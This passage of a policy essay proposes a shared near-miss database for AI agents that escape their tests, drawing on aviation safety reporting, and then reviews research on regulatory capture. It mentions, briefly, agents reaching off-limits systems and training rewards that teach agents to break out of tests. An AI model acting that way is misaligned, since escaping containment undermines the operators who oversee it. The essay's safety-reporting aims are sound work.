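A useful database would first require companies to agree on what counts as a near miss. They could define it, for instance, as any case in which an agent under test reaches a system its operators meant to put off limits. The definition should not depend on harm, and should be clear enough that two companies would classify the same event the same way. The FAA's trouble defining a close call suggests that agreeing on a definition will take longer than people expect.

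It would also need logs of the agents' instructions and actions, which are the closest equivalent to flight data and would let analysts check a company's explanation of what happened. Employees' reports could explain why a person ignored an alarm, which logs cannot.

Analysts would need to know how much testing each company does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer reports 40 escapes in 2 million agent runs and another reports 10 in 100,000:

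40 ÷ 2,000,000 = 20 per million runs

10 ÷ 100,000 = 100 per million runs

The second developer has a quarter as many escapes as the first but five times the rate. A database that recorded only incidents would make the more dangerous operation look safer and penalise companies that search hardest for problems.

The data would need a holder that neither sells AI models nor fines the companies that do. A research organisation or a national institute could do this, but its commercial ties would need careful checking, given the complaints about the Code's contractors. The database should also be connected to a body that can assign a fix to a named company and follow it up, or it will repeat the failure at Washington's airport.

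Finally, companies would need some protection for what they contribute. The AI Office cannot promise to ignore serious incidents, because the law requires companies to report them. It might be able to promise not to punish companies on the basis of near-miss reports, with exceptions like the FAA's for recklessness and falsification. Companies would have to submit these reports in addition to the compulsory ones. Otherwise a company could report a serious breach to the protected pool and claim immunity from punishment.

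### Whether removing names would hide anything

ASIAS had 41 member airlines in 2020, so a random guess at which one filed an anonymous report would be right about 2 percent of the time. With seven AI developers, it would be right about 14 percent of the time. The report's details would narrow the possibilities further. For example, if it described an unreleased model that could break into another company's systems, only two or three developers might fit, and people in the industry would probably know which one it was.

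This is a strong objection to copying ASIAS exactly. Companies would contribute under a promise of anonymity that nobody could keep, and the first leak could end the arrangement. Removing more detail would not solve the problem, because developers would learn very little from a report vague enough to fit all of them.

Developers' ability to recognise each other is a weaker objection to sharing itself. CAST's first team worked from published accident reports, and everybody knew which airline had crashed. Its members could talk openly because rules governed how they used each other's information. AI developers could likewise accept being recognised by the others, provided that nobody may use the material for marketing, lawsuits or fines. Removing names would still protect individual employees, since a large developer has thousands of them.

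The organisation holding the data could also publish the lesson from a report without publishing the report itself. A warning that certain kinds of training reward can teach agents to break out of their tests would be useful to every developer, including those outside the pool, and need not mention who discovered it. Having so few developers would also make representation easier than it is in CAST, which needs trade associations to represent dozens of airlines and assumes that their members will do what the associations agree. Every developer of the most capable models could send its own engineers to the meeting and answer for its own fixes.

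## How researchers tell capture from useful cooperation

If AI developers' engineers met regularly with the AI Office to study each other's failures, the office's staff would learn a great deal, but they might also start to think like the companies. Since at least the 1950s, researchers have argued about how to tell whether a regulator is learning from an industry or serving it.

### Regulation as something an industry obtains

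The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article, though people now closely associate the two.

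An industry may want four things from the state: subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Limits on new competitors are often worth more than subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new companies that take a share of it. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled entry to the US airline business and had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

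Voters put up with this because paying attention is expensive. Stigler put the cost of oil import quotas to Americans at $5 billion a year or more. With about 200 million Americans at the time, that is:

$5 billion ÷ 200 million = $25 per person

Hardly anyone would study oil policy and organise a campaign to save $25 a year, but the oil companies had fortunes at stake. Airline passengers are in a similar position because each bears only a tiny part of the risk that a safety rule removes.

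Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits where trucks competed with them, mainly on short routes, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. The limits were indeed higher where farms had more trucks, rail journeys were longer and roads were better. These three factors explained half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He admitted that a second test, on occupational licensing, gave weaker results.

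This method's weakness is that it infers a rule's purpose from who gains by it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) quotes the economist Roger Noll's objection that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will almost always find some. By Stigler's reasoning, equipment makers might have obtained the FAA's rule on terrain warnings, because it guaranteed them a market. But the rule also saved lives, and the makers' profits are no evidence that they brought the rule about.

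Stigler was mostly concerned with rules that keep competitors out. Safety regulation raises a different worry, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, where an industry gets rules or enforcement weaker than lawmakers intended or the public interest requires. Most complaints about the Code are of this kind.

### Why cooperation and capture grow together

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, describe regulation as a game that a company and an agency play many times. They borrow an example about sulphur pollution from the political scientist John Scholz. Each cell gives the pollution removed and the cost to the company:

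| | Agency is flexible | Agency insists on every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

In a single round, the company saves money by evading the rules and the agency removes more pollution by enforcing them strictly, whatever the other side does. They end up removing 75 tons at a cost to the company of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. If they expect to keep dealing with each other, they can reach the better result. The agency stays flexible while the company cooperates, responds to cheating with strict enforcement, and becomes flexible again when the company complies.

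The repeated contact that makes cooperation possible also gives people time to become friends or arrange bribes. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a 1986 study, co-written by Braithwaite, of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. Agencies were less inclined to prosecute if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors to the same companies, and recruited many inspectors from the industry. Both healthy cooperation and capture would produce this pattern, so researchers cannot use a low number of prosecutions to tell them apart.

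The usual protections against capture, such as rotating inspectors or giving them less discretion, make corruption harder but also leave inspectors and companies less chance to build trust.

Ayres and Braithwaite go further and argue that a regulator should care somewhat about the company's interests. They model this as a weighted average:

regulator's payoff = (1 − w) × agency's original payoff + w × company's payoff

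Here w is 0 for a regulator who ignores the company's interests and 1 for one who is completely captured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5.

- Being strict with a cooperative company is worth 5 × (1 − w) to the regulator. This is less than the 4 from cooperating once w is above 0.2.
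- Going easy on a cheating company is worth 5 × w. This is more than the 2 from strict enforcement once w is above 0.4.

When w is between 0.2 and 0.4, the regulator treats honest companies fairly and still punishes cheats. Above 0.4, cheats go unpunished. This middle range can disappear with other payoffs, and nobody can measure w in a real official. But the model explains why some sympathy for an industry can improve regulation while more of it does harm.

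### The case for a third party at the table

To keep the benefits of cooperation, Ayres and Braithwaite would bring in a public-interest group, an idea they first set out in their 1991 article *Tripartism*. The group would have three rights:

- to see all the information the regulator has
- to sit at the table when the regulator and the company make a deal
- to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator

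An inspector could no longer let a company off quietly, because a group that could go to court would be watching. The group could be acting in its own interest, like a trade union in workplace safety or an association of car rental firms concerned with the quality of cars. Most Australian states had recently reformed workplace safety along these lines, giving elected union representatives rights to take part in inspections and pursue enforcement.

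Companies can capture the third party too. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting rival groups compete for the seat and rival candidates within a group compete to represent it. They also accept that legal rights are of little use to a group without money or expertise, so they want the state to help pay for technical advisers. The article *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that they still underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical" and ask for practical trials.

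Neither aviation nor the EU has gone this far. Unions have a seat on CAST but can't enforce a fix, and civil society groups had no seat at the providers' workshops on the Code. The right to information would be the hardest to add to ASIAS, because Ayres and Braithwaite want every member of the public-interest group to have it. It would be more realistic to give access only to a few representatives, bound by the same confidentiality rules as the airlines, though the group's other members would have to trust them.

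### Swamping a regulator with information

A regulator can also lose control of a rule without becoming sympathetic to anybody. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) describes how this happens under American law. An agency must consider every comment it receives on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency overlooks an important point. This gives companies good reason to submit a lot of technical material, and the agency good reason to respond with long, defensive rules. Groups with less money eventually stop following the details.

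The effect on a small charity is the same even if the company does not intend it and sincerely believes that each of its 200 pages matters.

Wagner cites a preliminary study she co-wrote of US rules on toxic air pollutants. Industry took part in making every rule and sent more than 76 percent of the comments. Public-interest participants, even counting state and local regulators, commented on fewer than half of the rules and sent an average of 5 percent of the comments. On average, the agency made more than ten changes that weakened a rule between the proposal and the final version, and only two that strengthened it.

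These figures are good evidence of an imbalance but weaker evidence that it made the rules worse. Some of the industry's technical objections were probably correct, and an agency that expects objections may propose a stricter rule than it wants. A count also gives a trivial correction the same weight as a major exemption.

Another of Wagner's examples shows why the last stage of rule-making deserves close attention. A rule on preserving wood drew comments from 267 people and groups, but only three groups took part in the later court case. Two environmental organisations had won changes during the drafting but stayed out of the case, and the case undid some of those changes. Similarly, the public could not see the Chairs' last three months of work on the Code.

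Wagner's remedies include giving agencies time to develop a first proposal away from interest groups, appointing advocates for unrepresented people, and having judges defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups has taken part. The Code's drafting did not follow the first remedy, because providers met the Chairs before there was a draft.

### Capture through outlook and status

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, tries to explain why US financial regulators agreed so often with banks before the crisis of 2007–2009. Bribery and the hope of a better-paid job are incomplete explanations, because many officials seem to have honestly believed that freer markets would benefit the public. Kwak suggests three influences that make people more likely to accept an argument, whatever its merits:

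- identity: the person making it seems to belong to their own group
- status: they look up to that person
- relationships: they know that person and will meet them again

He describes a 2010 meeting at a large bank where an executive introduced himself to someone he thought worked for the new consumer protection agency. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's existing regulator.

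Gary Gensler, who chaired the US derivatives regulator, said in early 2011 that probably more than 90 percent of its 475 recent outside meetings were with larger institutions or corporations.

Much of Kwak's evidence comes from experiments on people who aren't regulators. In one, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random. Regulators plausibly have the same weakness, but the experiments can't show how much it affected a particular decision. Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome.

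He expects cultural capture to matter most when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to examine it. AI fits that description well, since the AI Office has few evaluators and the companies they judge employ many of the field's best-known researchers. This is a reason to watch for cultural capture in AI regulation, but it does not show that capture has happened.

### A standard of proof

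Carpenter and Moss, whose book includes Kwak's chapter, think that people diagnose capture far too readily. They would require anyone alleging it to do three things:

1. State what the public interest is, in a way that evidence could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

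In a hypothetical case, a law tells an agency to save lives wherever the benefits exceed the costs, with each life valued at $10 million. The agency drafts a fire safety rule that requires sprinklers on the car decks of ferries. After meeting with ferry companies, it drops the sprinklers and requires crew patrols instead.

| | Lives saved | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft: sprinklers | 6 | $60 million | $30 million | $30 million |
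| Final rule: patrols | 1 | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |

The first step comes from the law and the calculation. A critic can challenge them, for example by arguing that $10 million is too high or too low a value for a life.

The second step requires dated drafts and the test results behind them. On these figures, the change reduces the public's net benefits by $25 million and saves the companies money. But if new tests had shown that the sprinklers would save only three lives, their benefit would be $30 million, equal to their cost. The patrols would then be the better rule, and switching to them would need no further explanation.

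The third step takes the most work. An investigator would need letters or minutes showing that the companies asked for patrols before the agency changed its mind. Internal emails might show that the companies knew the sprinklers worked and wanted to avoid paying for them. The investigator would also have to consider other causes, such as a government order to cut the cost of regulation. Testimony from agency staff, or notes showing that until the meeting they had meant to keep the sprinklers, would help identify the cause.

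If all this evidence turned up, it would show what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because the public is still $5 million better off with the final rule than with no rule. The sensible response is to put the sprinklers back. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule, or with a completely new rule and agency.

Under this standard, a regulator's mistake is not enough to show capture. In April 2011, a Southwest aircraft lost a piece of its fuselage skin about five feet long in flight and made an emergency landing. Reiss (2012) notes in *The Benefits of Capture* that the NTSB's early findings showed no missed inspections, and that neither the FAA, the airline nor the manufacturer had expected cracks in that place. Although the airline's missed inspections of 2007 made it natural to suspect the FAA of being too friendly again, there was no sign that the airline had steered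 the FAA into this mistake.

The drawback is that very few cases will ever meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss name the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of airline entry as the nearest American example, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove. They admit that their standard may miss real capture. It also fits cultural capture badly, since officials may adopt an industry's outlook without any company planning it.

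The company and the regulator usually hold the evidence for the third step. When they meet in private and publish no minutes, a verdict of "not proven" is not very reassuring. This is the case for the check on third-party training data that was dropped from the Code.

### What research on the FAA's voluntary programmes found

Reiss thinks the word "capture" is unhelpful because it labels a close relationship as bad before anyone has looked at the results. She prefers to ask when such relationships serve the public, and the FAA's voluntary reporting programmes are one of her main examples.

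The FAA has used such programmes since 1975, and 73 airlines signed agreements to take part between 1990 and 2009. They produced about 900,000 reports. In the most relevant study Reiss cites, a 2011 dissertation, the political scientist Russell Mills found a connection between voluntary reports and the FAA's airworthiness directives, which are compulsory orders about particular types of aircraft. This connection is more informative than the number of reports, because it suggests that the FAA used what it learned to impose requirements on airlines.

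Issuing a directive does not prove that it prevented an accident. Reiss writes that the effect on safety was presumably good but is hard to measure. Her article reviews existing work and contains no new data, and she says she cannot show that voluntary reporting caused the fall in fatal accidents. But she goes too far in adding that the close relationship "certainly did not harm" safety. Nobody knows how safe flying would have been under a stricter FAA, and the Southwest case, which she also describes, is evidence of at least some harm.

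Because airlines joined over 19 years, researchers could in principle compare early joiners with late ones. They would need a measure of safety other than voluntary reports, since joining a reporting programme is bound to increase the number of reports.

Reiss contrasts the FAA with the Minerals Management Service, which collected royalties from oil and gas companies. An official investigation found that the agency's staff had accepted meals, drinks and lodging from the industry. Kwak quotes an employee there who said almost all the inspectors in his area had worked for oil companies on the platforms they now inspected. Both agencies were close to their industries, so closeness alone is a poor guide to whether the public benefits.

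### Why keeping a distance also fails

Reiss gives good reasons to doubt that a regulator can avoid capture by treating companies as opponents. The FAA had only about 4,000 inspectors for all the aircraft in the United States, so it depended on what people in the industry were willing to report. If the law forces companies to hand over information, they can bury the important facts in a mass of documents, which is the problem Wagner describes.

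Harsh enforcement can also cause resentment, and Reiss cites research suggesting that beyond some point, harsher enforcement reduces compliance. But she also cites studies of workplace safety in which penalties helped.

Reiss sees a choice between partial, self-serving information and too little information. That is sometimes the case, particularly for hazards that only an employee would notice. But a regulator can collect some data without industry's goodwill, as the FAA did by tracking helicopters near Washington. It can also check a sample of what companies report. Reiss recognises the danger that officials who trust a company will stop checking.

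Ayres and Braithwaite propose that a regulator start with persuasion and move through increasingly severe penalties, up to revoking the company's licence. They expect the regulator to need the severe penalties less often if companies believe it is willing to use them.

The law can also give companies better reasons to be helpful. *Enlightened Regulatory Capture* argues that in US cybersecurity regulation, the structure of the process aligned companies' interests with the public's, which made it safer to use the companies' expertise. It concedes that earlier US experiments with writing rules by consensus had mixed results.

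### Signs an outsider can look for

Capture is hard to prove, but some features of a partnership make it more or less likely:

- Common or private hazards: companies have more reason to be honest about a danger they all face than about a fault that only one of them would have to pay for.
- A measured outcome: the partners name a result in advance, such as fewer runway accidents, and outsiders can check whether it happened.
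- Independent investigation: somebody other than the company and its regulator establishes what went wrong.
- Parties with opposing interests: people who bear the risk have a seat, see the evidence and can afford expert advice.
- Power to compel: the regulator can demand information and impose a fix, and has recently done so.
- A public record: drafts, minutes and reasons for changes are available, so that an outsider can trace who asked for what and when.
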